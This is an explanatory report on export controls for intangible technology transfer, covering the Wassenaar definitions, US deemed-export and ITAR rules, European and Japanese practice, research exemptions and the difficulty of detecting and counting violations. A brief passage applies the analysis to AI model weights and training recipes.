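# Export Controls on Know-How: Intangible Technology Transfer, Its Enforcement Record, and AI Models

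## What intangible technology transfer is and who controls it

Export controls are laws that require a licence before certain goods, software or knowledge pass to another country or, in some systems, to a foreign person within the country. They apply to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Much of what they cover is knowledge or software passed on without shipping an object, whether by email, download, speech, teaching or remote access. This is usually called intangible technology transfer (ITT).

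Suppose an engineer at an American jet engine company emails a supplier abroad the drawing of a turbine blade, which is on a control list. The supplier cannot get the casting right, so she explains over the phone how fast to cool the mould and which flaws matter. Later she opens the same drawing on her screen for a colleague, a foreign national on a work visa. She has shipped nothing, yet under US rules the email, the call and showing the drawing may each be an export that needs a licence. Lawyers call showing the drawing to the colleague a deemed export, because US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's own country.

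The standard vocabulary for these acts appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006), a two-page text from a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use items. The text defines technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. It can take the form of documents, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or of technical assistance, which means instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting. The engineer's drawing is therefore technology in written form, and her advice on the telephone is technical assistance. Software is a separate category, so if she had attached the program that steers the milling machine, she would have sent software as well.

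The term "technical data" causes confusion. In the Wassenaar text it means the written form of any technology, but in US arms-export law it means information about defence articles, and US dual-use rules use the word "technology" instead. Both US terms can appear in a single entry, as in the Federal Register (2025), where the dual-use entry on ammunition controls "technology" and refers readers to the munitions list for "technical data" on military ammunition.

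The drawing and the telephone call differ in the kind of knowledge they convey, as well as in their legal labels. A drawing is written, or explicit, knowledge, and anyone who can read it can learn everything in it. What the engineer said on the phone was partly tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Bromley and Maletta (2018), in *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, trace the idea to Michael Polanyi, who observed that expert scientists know more than they can tell. They also describe how the Chinese company Xian Aero-Engine approached Rolls-Royce in the 1970s to buy the Spey jet engine and assemble it locally, hoping to learn enough to build its own version. The company gained valuable insight into the design and was offered British training, but the effort largely failed. The production run was small,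 and the Chinese engineers were reluctant to show the British what they were doing, so they could make little use of the help.

Stewart (2016), in *Examining intangible controls*, turns this into a simple model in which making anything difficult requires equipment, materials, written information and tacit knowledge, combined over repeated attempts. His example is carbon fibre in China, where firms had lawfully bought equipment, taken over foreign companies and hired outside experts, but by the time he wrote could produce only the most common industrial grades in any volume. Stewart also reads the official definitions of technology as aimed mainly at written knowledge. That slightly overstates the case, since the Wassenaar text explicitly names training and working knowledge, but the definitions are most exact about documents. This emphasis is awkward because Stewart's own cases indicate that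 documents alone do not give a state the capability to produce a weapon.

### Who makes the rules

National governments issue export licences; no world body does. Governments whose industries supply sensitive goods meet in four groups, agree on lists of what each should control, and then pass their own laws.

| Group | What its lists are meant to restrain | Code letter in the UK control list |
| --- | --- | --- |
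| Wassenaar Arrangement | Build-ups of conventional arms and related dual-use items | W |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles and other unmanned delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction | M |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear weapons | N and T |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological weapons | A |

The letters come from the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), which prints one beneath each entry that began as an international agreement. Each letter marks wording that the group supplied and a British statute made legally binding.

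The lists are not binding by themselves. *Intangible Threats* (Montiel, 2025) describes the missile group as an informal agreement with no enforcement mechanism, and presents this as partly an advantage because it lets governments adopt new controls gradually. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Guidelines on Internal Compliance Programmes for Dual-Use Goods and Technologies* also leave the main work of control to each state's own authorities. In 2000, the Wassenaar states adopted eighteen enforcement practices, which the U.S. Department of Commerce welcomed and described as "nonbinding".

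The commitment to control knowledge is looser still, and has long been so. Wassenaar's predecessor was the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which Western states restricted trade with the Soviet bloc from 1950. Bromley and Maletta recount that in the 1970s COCOM's members agreed to control technology for everything on their lists, but only as far as their national legislation allowed. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* dates the agreement on a successor to December 1995. Wassenaar's members likewise expect one another to control intangible technology only as far as their laws permit. In 2006 they were still advising each other to define in national law what counts as an intangible export and when it takes place, which suggests that their laws still differed. Similar work continues in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Good Practices*, with a guidance paper on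 intangible transfers that the group's members endorsed at Cape Town in July 2025.

The one firmer obligation comes from UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), which requires every state to set up domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials, which it defines to include technology. The resolution says the controls must be "appropriate" but doesn't specify how strict they must be.

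The law that binds an engineer is therefore national, or in Europe partly supranational. The United States has two main systems. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles and their technical data. The European Union's dual-use regulation incorporates the lists of all four groups, but each member state's authorities grant or refuse the licences and keep wider discretion over military goods. The EU replaced its 2009 regulation in 2021. Britain kept the 2009 text when it left the Union and has amended it separately since.

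These systems overlap considerably but not completely. Bromley and Maletta note that the 2009 regulation covered spoken technology only when someone described it over the telephone, because EU trade law could not govern the movement of people. The regulation would have covered the engineer's call abroad, but her conversation at the next desk would have been controlled only if a member state had added its own rule.

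### Why governments began to control knowledge

A country that learns to build a machine no longer has to buy it from abroad, and it can improve the design. Cold War governments recognized this early. COCOM's controls covered technology as well as goods, and the ITAR, which the National Academies date to 1954, applied to the design, production, repair and operation of weapons. The technology controls were among COCOM's most contentious. European governments and companies complained that they hurt trade and doubted that they did much to slow the Soviet economy.

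Enforcement against the export of know-how came slowly. In 1962, when COCOM was twelve years old, the US government penalised an American company, Hydrocarbon Research Inc., in what the historians Mario Daniels and John Krige call the first punishment of a US firm for exporting unclassified know-how. The penalty was for exporting knowledge without a licence, and did not depend on that knowledge being a military secret. It is unclear from the date alone whether American firms had obeyed the rules until then or officials had missed violations.

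The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) makes the fullest early argument for giving priority to know-how in export controls. It is generally known as the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired the task force. Four subcommittees drawn from industry and government studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. All four concluded that the most important thing is design and manufacturing know-how, which the report describes as "the detail of how to do things". Applied research mattered less, and finished products less still. The task force thought that taking a product apart rarely reveals how its maker currently produces it.

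To show which transfers were most dangerous, the task force ranked seventeen ways of passing on technology. Turnkey factories, which the seller delivers ready to run, and licences with extensive teaching came at the top, closely followed by training in high-technology fields. Engineering documents and consulting were in the middle, and product sales, sales brochures and trade exhibits came near or at the bottom. The receiver learns more when the giver teaches more actively. Licences appear in three different places, depending on how much know-how comes with them, and the task force concluded that the name of a deal is a poor guide to what it transfers.

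The task force therefore criticized the licensing system. The export office was receiving more than two hundred applications a day, about a tenth of them for Communist countries, and it seemed to give a routine product sale the same attention as a contract to teach a manufacturing process. The task force wanted officials to approve most products quickly, accept that some undesirable technology would leak out, and spend the time saved on the few transfers that conveyed know-how. It also did not trust buyers' promises about how they would use know-how. If a buyer promises to keep a computer in a civilian office, an inspector can at least visit the office, but know-how, once released, can "neither be taken back nor controlled", and it serves as a base for further gains.

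The task force based its ranking on its members' experience, without measurements, and admitted that the ranking was "obviously arbitrary". Many members also ran companies that stood to gain from quicker approval of product sales. However, subcommittees from four rather different industries arrived at nearly the same order, and the industry members were asking for tighter control over something that firms like theirs were selling. In three of the four industries, they found companies willing to sell know-how that competitors regarded as proprietary, either for large cash payments or in the hope of exclusive access to a state-run market. Jet engines were the exception, but a recent incident had made the task force doubt that foreign engine makers would hold back. This experience counts against the assumption that companies' desire to protect their secrets will restrict transfers as an export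 control would.

In the same report, the Defense Science Board acknowledged that enforcement would be difficult. When American citizens worked as consultants in Communist countries, or citizens of those countries trained in American laboratories, the people involved might not know that the law applied to them, and the government might not know that the transfer was happening. The law plainly forbade Americans from setting up firms abroad to pass on embargoed technology, but violations were hard to discover. The Board nevertheless proposed concentrating controls on teaching and close collaboration, the transfers that leave the least evidence for inspectors to find.

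That difficulty now extends to artificial intelligence. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored as files, and anyone who has them can run the model. A training recipe is the methods, settings, data choices and code a developer uses to train a model. Part of it is in documents and code, and part is the skill of people who have trained models before.

The Bucy report's account of know-how fits a recipe for making a model quite well, but it fits the model's weights badly. The task force believed that the essential detail of a technology was unlikely to escape by accident because somebody had to teach it, whereas a person who copies a file of weights has a working model without learning how it was made. Like the engineer's email and telephone call, both recipes and weights can cross a border without a physical shipment to inspect. The authorities seldom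 see a breach, which makes it hard to judge what a control achieves. A short list of known violations could mean that most people obey the rule or that most breaches go unnoticed, and the case for extending such controls to AI depends a good deal on which is closer to the truth.

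## What the rules cover and what they exempt

A transfer of know-how is a violation only if a rule covers it, so the scope of the rules limits what an enforcement record can contain. The starting point is the General Technology Note, a few sentences in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022). Bromley and Maletta found that the other supplier groups and the European Union use nearly the same words, and Global Affairs Canada repeats them in Canada's guide.

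Under the note, states control technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. "Required" covers only the portion of the technology that a maker needs to reach the performance levels, characteristics or functions that put the item on the list. If a list covers furnaces that reach 2,000 degrees, the design of the heating element that makes this temperature possible is "required", but knowledge of how to weld the casing is not, because people weld the casings of cooler furnaces in the same way. The design stays under control even if an engineer later puts the same heating element in a cooler furnace that no list covers.

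In the early 1990s, COCOM narrowed its technology controls to this test. This change probably excluded much of the manufacturing skill that the Bucy report described as most valuable. Keeping a process steady and spotting a bad batch early are useful for listed and unlisted products alike, so an engineer can teach both without disclosing the "required" portion.

The note then exempts some technology that meets the test. A seller may provide the minimum that a customer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair an item approved for export, except for a few list entries. The note also exempts the minimum information needed for a patent application and technology "in the public domain", which Bromley and Maletta describe as available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Finally, it exempts "basic scientific research", which is work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental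 principles, with no specific practical aim.

Other provisions cover more than the note does. Wassenaar's munitions list includes key technology for complete weapons factories, even where it does not control the factory's components. The EU's 2009 regulation covered nuclear technology "directly associated" with listed items, which is broader than "required". All four supplier groups also have catch-all controls, which can require a licence for an unlisted item because of what the buyer intends to do with it.

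Officials and exporters can disagree in good faith about where the "required" portion ends. Germany's licensing office published a guide with examples in 2016. Under Dutch guidance, a description over the telephone is controlled only if it is detailed enough for the listener to reproduce the information. An exporter usually makes the first judgement alone, and a company that reads "required" too narrowly will not apply for a licence or suspect that it has broken the law.

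In its 2006 best practices, the Wassenaar Arrangement recommended that national laws state the public-domain and research exemptions explicitly. It also asked members to make exporters record what technology they transferred, when and to whom, and to inspect those exporters regularly. The practices include training for investigators, surveillance of suspects and penalties for offenders. But the record-keeping applies to licensed transfers, so inspectors have no such record of a transfer that nobody thought needed a licence.

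### The American deemed-export test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part 734 of the EAR, contains the current rules on deemed exports. A compliance officer works through six questions to decide whether an employer needs a licence before a foreign colleague sees a document.

1. Is the information subject to the EAR? Sections 734.2 and 734.3 bring in everything in the United States and everything of American origin abroad, then remove published information, the results of fundamental research, published patents and the content of ordinary university courses. They also remove anything that another department controls exclusively, such as technical data on weapons.
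2. Which list entry covers it? The Commerce Control List, in part 774, gives each entry a number. Anything that is subject to the EAR but not on the list has the label EAR99 and seldom needs a licence.
3. Will there be a release? Under section 734.15, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either of these orally or in writing.
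4. Which country counts? Under section 734.13(b), it is the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.
5. Does that entry need a licence for that country? The officer compares the entry's reasons for control with the Country Chart in part 738.
6. Does a licence exception apply? Part 740 contains standing permissions with conditions attached. One of them, called TSR, is available only after the recipient has given a written assurance.

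Suppose the jet engine engineer is about to open her drawing on the screen for a colleague who is on a work visa and is a citizen only of France. The company keeps the drawing confidential, so it is subject to the EAR. Suppose it contains technology covered by paragraph a.11 of entry 9E003, which concerns aircraft engines. The drawing will show him how to produce the part, so opening the file for him is a release, and because of his citizenship the release counts as an export to France. A 2006 rule in the Federal Register required a licence to export technology under that paragraph to any country except Canada. Under that rule, the company needs a licence before she opens the file, unless an exception applies.

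If the colleague were still a French citizen but had become a permanent resident of Canada last year, the company would not need a licence, because his most recent status would be Canadian and the rule makes an exception for Canada. If he had instead been born Canadian and become a French citizen last year, France would be the country that counts and the company would need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that the last status obtained governs, and that the rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens of the United States.

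The test is easy to apply because it depends on a fact recorded in a document. It doesn't cover the colleague's loyalties or where he plans to work next, which are closer to what a government would like to know. If he became an American permanent resident, nothing he then learned at work would be a deemed export, even if he learned everything his employer knows about the part and later took a job in France. Sending the drawing to France would still be an export.

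A deemed export can involve source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. Giving a compiled program to a foreign colleague in the United States is therefore not a deemed export, although emailing the same program abroad is an ordinary export. BIS can also exempt deemed exports from a particular control, as it did in 2022 with new restrictions on advanced chip technology.

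The meaning of "release" has changed. *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from the university association COGR, reproduces an older version of the dual-use rule, which counted applying personal knowledge or experience abroad as a release of technology if it was gained in the United States. The current version has no such clause. A returning engineer who explains a controlled process to her new colleagues is still releasing technology, but the present definition does not seem to cover her using what she learned to do her own work better.

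American controls also apply to know-how after it has left the United States. A French company that shows controlled American technology to a Brazilian employee makes a deemed re-export, though section 734.20 allows many such releases to regular employees. Foreign technology mixed with controlled American technology generally falls outside the EAR if the American part is worth no more than 25 per cent of the total, or 10 per cent where the destination is a heavily sanctioned country such as Iran. The company must file a one-time report before it relies on this rule. Drawings and methods seldom have a market price, so the percentage depends heavily on the company's own estimate. Some jet engine technology has no exempt percentage, and a foreign designer can bring his own work under American law just by consulting an American drawing.

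### The stricter rules for arms

The State Department's rules for weapons use similar vocabulary and are stricter in several respects. Older compliance guides can give outdated section numbers, because the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) reorganised the definitions in part 120 from September of that year. Technical data is now defined in section 120.33, public domain in 120.34 and export in 120.50.

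*Technical data*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines the term as information, other than software, required for purposes such as the design, development, production or manufacture of defence articles. The definition excludes general principles commonly taught in schools and universities, as New Mexico Consortium's *Export Control Definitions* explains. It also excludes basic marketing information and general descriptions of a weapon system.

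The arms export rules treat nationality differently from the dual-use rules. Under section 120.50(b), which CustomsMobile reproduces, releasing technical data to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to every country where that person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. An engineer who grew up as a Chinese citizen, became a Canadian citizen and gave up her Chinese citizenship would count as Canadian for dual-use technology, but as both Canadian and Chinese for technical data. The State Department's policy is to refuse arms exports to China. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives the university's researchers both rules, which they may have to apply in the same laboratory.

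UT Martin's *Licenses and Exclusions* describes an exemption that lets a university share information in the United States with a foreign full-time employee without an ITAR licence. The employee must live at a permanent American address while employed and must not be a national of an embargoed country. The university must also warn the employee in writing not to pass the information to other foreign nationals. A graduate student who is not a full-time employee does not qualify.

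The public-domain rule is narrower than its dual-use counterpart. In the text CustomsMobile reproduces, it covers information available in bookshops, public libraries and patents, and what speakers present at open conferences in the United States. It also covers unlimited release in any other form, but only after the responsible government department has approved it. Under the EAR, posting unclassified technology on a public website is usually enough without such approval.

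The arms rules also control assistance itself. Performing a defence service for a foreign person is an export, whether in the United States or abroad. Section 124.1 requires approval for such a service even if the American providing it uses only public information. A consultant who helps a foreign army improve a missile therefore needs approval even if all her advice comes from textbooks. Because the State Department controls the teaching as well as the content, its rules are closer to the Bucy report's view of know-how than the EAR's definition of release is.

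### Published information and fundamental research

The two largest exemptions in the EAR protect open science, and they apply at different times. The published-information exclusion, in section 734.7, applies once information is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. This includes information published in a journal that anyone can subscribe to or presented at a trade show that is generally open to interested people. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to a journal editor or a foreign co-author, as long as the writer intends it to become public if accepted.

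BIS has made exceptions to this exclusion for two kinds of file that people can use directly. Published encryption software can remain subject to the EAR unless its source code is publicly available and meets certain conditions. A file for producing a firearm also remains subject to the EAR when posted on the internet if it is ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer.

The fundamental research exclusion, in section 734.8, applies earlier, while research is still under way. It covers technology and software arising from research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared, if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treat research intended for publication as fundamental even if no journal accepts it.

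Researchers can lose this protection through a contract. *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, guidance from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, warns the lab's scientists that they forfeit it if they accept a sponsor's right to approve publication or a limit on the citizenship of the research team. A sponsor may still briefly review a draft to protect patent rights or remove its own confidential information. The exclusion covers only the results of the research, so a controlled design that a company lends a university for the work stays controlled.

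The policy behind this exclusion is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985 after several years of argument over whether open American universities were helping the Soviet military. It states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that where national security requires control, the government should classify the information. The directive distinguishes fundamental research from industrial development, design and production, a distinction close to the one in the Bucy report. Unlike the directive, the published-information exclusion can also free manufacturing know-how from control if its owner publishes it.

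Under a note to section 734.8, results become subject to the EAR when a researcher, institution or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. If two laboratories made the same discovery, only the one that kept it secret would have to check whether it needs a licence. A rule based on how dangerous the discovery was would treat them alike. The present rule has a practical defence, which is that a licence requirement is of little use once everyone can read the information, while a laboratory that already keeps a secret can control who receives it.

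Europe's research exemption is narrower than the American one. In the United States, an engineering project with a practical aim can count as fundamental research if its results are open, whereas Wassenaar's definition depends on whether the work had a practical aim. Bromley and Maletta found that the EU regulation gave no further guidance and that member states had developed their own interpretations. Some leave decisions about sensitive papers mainly to ethics committees or other bodies within universities. The Dutch government required a virologist to get an export licence before publishing an influenza paper, and the dispute went to court. One proposal for applying the exemption more consistently uses technology readiness levels, a scale NASA introduced to measure a technology's maturity.

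### Encrypted files and remote use

An engineer who stores a controlled drawing with a cloud company may not know where its servers are, and each copy on a foreign server might once have counted as an export. BIS changed its rules in 2016, and the State Department followed with an interim rule in the Federal Register (2019). Neither agency now treats storing or sending data as an export if the data is properly encrypted.

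Section 734.18(a)(5) sets the conditions for dual-use technology. The information must be unclassified, and the owner must encrypt it end to end, so that nobody between the sender and the intended recipient can read it and no third party has the means to decrypt it. The encryption must meet a federal standard or be equally effective, and the owner must not intentionally store the file in a country under an American arms embargo. For technical data, eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* sets similar conditions in section 120.54 and also bars the owner from intentionally sending the file to a person in a proscribed country or sending it from one. Under both rules, data that merely passes through a country on the internet does not count as stored there.

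Under these provisions, a foreign administrator who can copy an encrypted file has not received its contents, but under section 734.19 a person who knowingly gives someone the password needs the same authorisation as for handing over the contents. The provisions help less when a cloud company has to process the information, because its computers must normally decrypt a drawing to edit it or a program to run it.

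Remote use raises a separate problem because the customer may never receive a copy of the software. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely on a provider's computers is not an export of that software. This fits the definition of export in section 734.13, which depends on a shipment, transmission or release. A customer abroad can therefore get most of the practical benefit of a program that never leaves the United States. The opinions are fairly weak authority, though, because BIS can revise its interpretation and each opinion addresses particular facts. A 2026 claim that access to an AI model is an export would depart from the reasoning in these opinions.

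### The same act under other laws

Other governments draw these lines differently. The table's entries for Germany, Britain and the Netherlands follow Bromley and Maletta's description of practice in 2018.

| Country | Storing a controlled file on a server abroad | Teaching controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | No export if the encryption and location meet the conditions | Deemed export, judged by latest citizenship or permanent residency |
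| Germany | Export if the server is outside the EU | Can be technical assistance, for example supervising a doctoral student |
| United Kingdom | No licence for the upload, but access from abroad can need one | Security screening of many foreign postgraduates before they study sensitive subjects |
| Netherlands | The reader's location decides, if the server is secure | Courts reject screening by nationality unless an international obligation requires it |
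| Japan | Generally no transfer if the owner stores it only for its own use | Licence for non-residents and for residents under strong foreign influence |

Email causes similar disagreement. In the EU, emailing controlled technology to someone outside the Union is an export, even if both people work for the same company. Bromley and Maletta report that some member states also treat reading such an email on a trip abroad as an export, while others see no breach as long as the traveller doesn't share the contents. The sender may not know that the recipient is travelling.

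European rules on technical assistance were limited for a long time. A joint action of 2000 required member states to control assistance that people established in the EU gave outside it, if it related to weapons of mass destruction. Governments only had to consider controlling assistance for military uses in embargoed countries, and EU rules did not cover assistance with other dual-use items. The EU's 2021 regulation closed part of this gap by covering assistance with listed items once the authorities have told the provider that the items may be used for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. It also covers assistance given inside the EU to a resident of a non-EU country who is there temporarily. The regulation is still much narrower than the American deemed-export rule, which applies even without any sign of a dangerous use.

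Many European countries instead decide who may come and study. Swedish officials examine residence permit applications that involve sensitive university subjects. France requires clearance to work in protected research areas, and the rule does not restrict people by nationality. Hungary is closer to the American model because its export controls apply when someone passes controlled technology to a foreign national in Hungary.

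Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to provide listed technology abroad or to a non-resident in Japan. Since May 2022, the trade ministry has also required one for providing it to residents, including Japanese citizens, whom a foreign government or organisation strongly influences, for example through an employment contract or large payments. This test matches the risk that worries governments more closely than a test of latest citizenship does, but universities can check a passport more easily than a researcher's sources of income.

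### Transfers that break no rule

Because of these limits, a country can lose valuable know-how without anyone breaking the law. The jet engine company could publish a paper on a new alloy, fund open research at a university with foreign students, and train the French colleague who had become a Canadian resident. It could teach a foreign airline to maintain engines the airline had lawfully bought. With a licence, it could send its best engineers to a foreign partner's factory for six months. These activities might make foreign engine makers more capable, but they would not appear in a list of violations. The Chinese carbon fibre firms in Stewart's study had also relied largely on lawful means.

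A low count of violations could therefore mean that people obey the rules, that authorities fail to detect breaches, or that many important transfers fall outside the rules or are licensed. The legal texts show that such transfers are possible, but not how many occur. Comparing counts between countries or years also requires caution, because the rules differ. A company that uploads an unencrypted drawing to an American server may have broken German law, while under British practice, a breach would depend on whether anyone had opened the file from abroad. If BIS had applied its 2022 chip controls to deemed exports, some ordinary conversations between colleagues would have become violations.

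## Why violations are hard to see and hard to count

When a rule covers a transfer, the authorities still have to learn that it took place, and their chances of doing so depend a good deal on whether anything was shipped. Suppose the jet engine company supplies three things to a foreign customer without the required licences: a machine tool for finishing turbine blades, an emailed drawing, and an hour of telephone advice from its engineer.

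The company has to declare the machine electronically. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Electronic Export Information (EEI) filing to the Automated Export System (AES)* lists what the declaration contains, including the parties' names and addresses, a description of the goods, their quantity and value, and the licence or other authority for the export. Under the trade regulations in the eCFR, officials use these filings to identify suspicious shipments and, if necessary, seize them before they leave. *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations* (Bauer and Bromley, 2019) explains that intangible transfers have no customs declaration or transport document for officials to examine.

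| Possible trace | Shipped machine | Emailed drawing | Telephone advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customs declaration | Yes | No | No |
| Carrier's record | Bill of lading or air waybill | Perhaps a delivery log at the email provider | Perhaps the numbers and length of the call |
| Server log | Only for related correspondence | Usually, until someone deletes it | Usually none |
| Something to inspect | The machine | Copies of the file | Nothing, unless someone took notes or made a recording |

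Customs officers don't see most machines either. Bauer and Bromley point out that most consignments stay in sealed containers, and that officers often struggle to recognise military and dual-use parts. The declaration helps officers choose which containers to open, and investigators can return to it later.

Under an exemption in the eCFR, exporters need not declare technology or software that requires no licence, apart from mass-market software. A company that wrongly judges its drawing to be uncontrolled will therefore probably file nothing, even if it posts the drawing on paper. Outside researchers can't readily check the filings that are made, because the law normally keeps them confidential, as the Federal Register's *Foreign Trade Regulations* (2008) explains.

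### How a transfer comes to light

There are at least eight ways for a government to learn of a violation:

- The exporter discloses it. Someone in the organisation must notice the breach and recognise it as one, and the managers must think that reporting it is worthwhile. SIU's *Handling Export Violations and Taking Corrective Actions*, a procedure at Southern Illinois University, advises that early detection and self-disclosure can reduce penalties.
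- The employer finds it in its own logs. This requires the employer to have labelled its controlled files and recorded who opened or sent them. Héau and Brockmann (2024), in *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software*, describe how the company 3D Systems emailed controlled designs to its Chinese subsidiary and probably missed the violations because its labelling and access controls were poor.
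- A colleague or other whistleblower reports it. That person must have seen the transfer, suspected that it was illegal and had somewhere to report it, such as the compliance hotline that SIU runs.
- Officers find it in a border search. To catch a drawing on a flash drive, Bauer and Bromley note, they must stop the right traveller, examine the drive and recognise the file as controlled technology. The authors consider this extremely unlikely without intelligence or a planned operation with a specialist.
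- Licensing officials notice something odd in the paperwork. In one Spanish case involving valves for Iran, the authorities began investigating after a company's export applications fell. This method needs a history of applications, which a company that has never applied doesn't have.
- An intelligence service learns of it. Héau and Brockmann report that states usually depend on intelligence to intervene in transfers of unlisted items. But Stewart observes that signals intelligence agencies do not typically monitor companies' compliance, so they are more likely to notice a known foreign weapons programme than an ordinary exporter's mistake.
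- An auditor finds it. The company must have kept its emails, download logs, help-desk reports or invoices, and the auditor must understand both the technology and the law. Bauer and Bromley found that few countries had auditors who specialised in this field.
- Someone discovers the technology abroad. An expert must get a look at the foreign product and then rule out independent invention, lawful purchase and copying from a finished item. By then, years may have passed.

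Most of these would miss the engineer's telephone call. If neither she nor a colleague reported it, an auditor might still find an invoice for her advice, or an intelligence service might have intercepted the call.

Late discovery also makes prosecution harder. According to Bauer and Bromley, British prosecutors can bring a strict liability case without proving that the offender knew of the controls, but they must bring it to court within six months of the offence. If a product turns up abroad three years later, prosecutors would have to bring a charge that requires proof of knowledge.

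### One equation with two unknowns

Let *N* be the number of violations in a year and *p* the detection rate, the share of them that the authorities learn of. The number of detected cases, *n*, is then on average

*n* = *pN*.

An outsider sees at most *n*, the number of detected cases. Ten cases a year are equally consistent with 20 violations and a detection rate of 50 per cent, or 1,000 violations and a detection rate of 1 per cent. Another twenty years of ten cases each would not show which is right. If the count doubled, violations might have doubled, or inspectors might have become twice as good at finding them.

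The published count may be smaller than *n*, because authorities do not turn every detected violation into a public case. If they learned of 100 violations out of 1,000 and dealt with 90 privately, outsiders would again see ten. The count also depends on whether it measures companies or violations. American authorities alleged 151 violations by one company, 3D Systems.

Detection rates also differ between kinds of violation, so the detected cases can be misleading about the rest. In an invented example, 9 per cent of 100 careless violations come to light, but only 0.1 per cent of 1,000 deliberate ones do. The authorities would learn of nine careless cases and one deliberate case. Carelessness would account for 90 per cent of the known cases, although about 91 per cent of all the violations were deliberate.

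Random inspection is one way to separate *p* from *N*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 companies hold controlled technology and auditors examine 200 chosen at random. If six have committed violations, the best estimate for the whole group is 3 per cent, or 300 companies. If the ordinary channels had exposed ten of those 300, they would have detected about 3 per cent of offenders. With a sample this small, the true number of offenders could plausibly be between about 110 and 640, but even that range would rule out a total of 20.

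To estimate how common violations are, auditors must choose companies at random. Bauer and Bromley quote the British customs authority's description of risk profiling, in which planned and targeted checks replace random ones. Targeting is a sensible way to catch offenders because officers check where they expect to find something, but the share of offenders among targeted companies is a poor guide to the share among all companies. Even a random audit would miss conversations that left no record and organisations not on the list from which auditors draw their sample.

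The other way is to compare two independent sources, as ecologists do when they estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose companies disclose 40 violations and intelligence reveals 25, including five that companies also disclosed. Companies disclosed five of those 25, so the detection rate for disclosure is about 20 per cent, and the total number of violations is about 40 divided by 0.2, or 200. Officials could similarly stage a known number of violations and measure what share their inspectors caught.

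The two-source estimate assumes that a violation found by one source is no more or less likely to be found by the other. If intelligence officers tip off a company, which then discloses the violation, the overlap grows and the estimated total is too low. If companies disclose mostly mistakes while intelligence agencies find mostly deliberate transfers, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The second problem is likely for know-how because the two sources depend on such different people.

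### Whether penalties deter

A low detection rate matters less if the penalty for those caught is severe enough. In the usual calculation, a violator compares the gain, *G*, with the penalty, *F*, multiplied by the chance *s* of having to pay it. The penalty deters if

*sF* > *G*.

The chance of punishment cannot exceed the chance of detection, and it is lower if some detected violators go unpunished. If a violation earns $1 million and the penalty is $10 million, the violator loses money on average only when the chance of punishment is above 10 per cent. At a 1 per cent chance, the expected penalty is $100,000, and the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to outweigh the gain.

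Legal limits can keep penalties well below the level needed to deter violations. For British strict liability offences, Bauer and Bromley give a maximum penalty of a fine of three times the retail value of the goods, six months in prison, or both. Considering money alone, an exporter whose profit was a fifth of the price would still gain on average if the chance of punishment was below one in 15. A drawing that the company has never offered for sale may have no retail value on which to base a fine.

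The calculation leaves out several things that companies and their staff fear. A judgment that names a company damages its reputation, as Bauer and Bromley point out. A ban on exporting could cost a manufacturer far more than a fine, because the manufacturer would lose lawful sales too. A prison sentence is hard to express in money, and an individual serves it even though most of the gain may go to the employer. When Bauer and Bromley wrote, maximum sentences in Europe ranged from no prison term in Slovakia to 30 years in France. People also act on how likely they think punishment is, and publicity about a few cases might make it seem much more likely than it is.

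Penalties do little directly to prevent honest mistakes. An engineer who believes her drawing is uncontrolled has no illegal gain to weigh against a fine. The threat of a fine might still lead her employer to train her and label its files. But outreach and training have almost no effect on deliberate offenders, according to Bauer and Bromley.

The same arithmetic makes self-disclosure look surprising. If reporting a violation halves a $10 million penalty, a company that cares only about money should report it only if it thinks the chance of being punished without reporting is above 50 per cent. Companies that disclose may believe that discovery is likely, perhaps because a customer or departing employee knows. They may also want to keep the regulator's trust or obey the law. A large number of disclosures would therefore show little about the detection rate among companies that don't disclose.

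### Reading a low count

The most reassuring explanation for a low count is that violations are rare. The best evidence for this would be random audits by competent inspectors that found few violations, especially if they covered universities as well as companies. It would also be evidence if a government doubled its audit staff and found hardly any more cases. Slow progress by foreign manufacturers would be weaker evidence, because they may have the documents but lack the tacit knowledge to use them.

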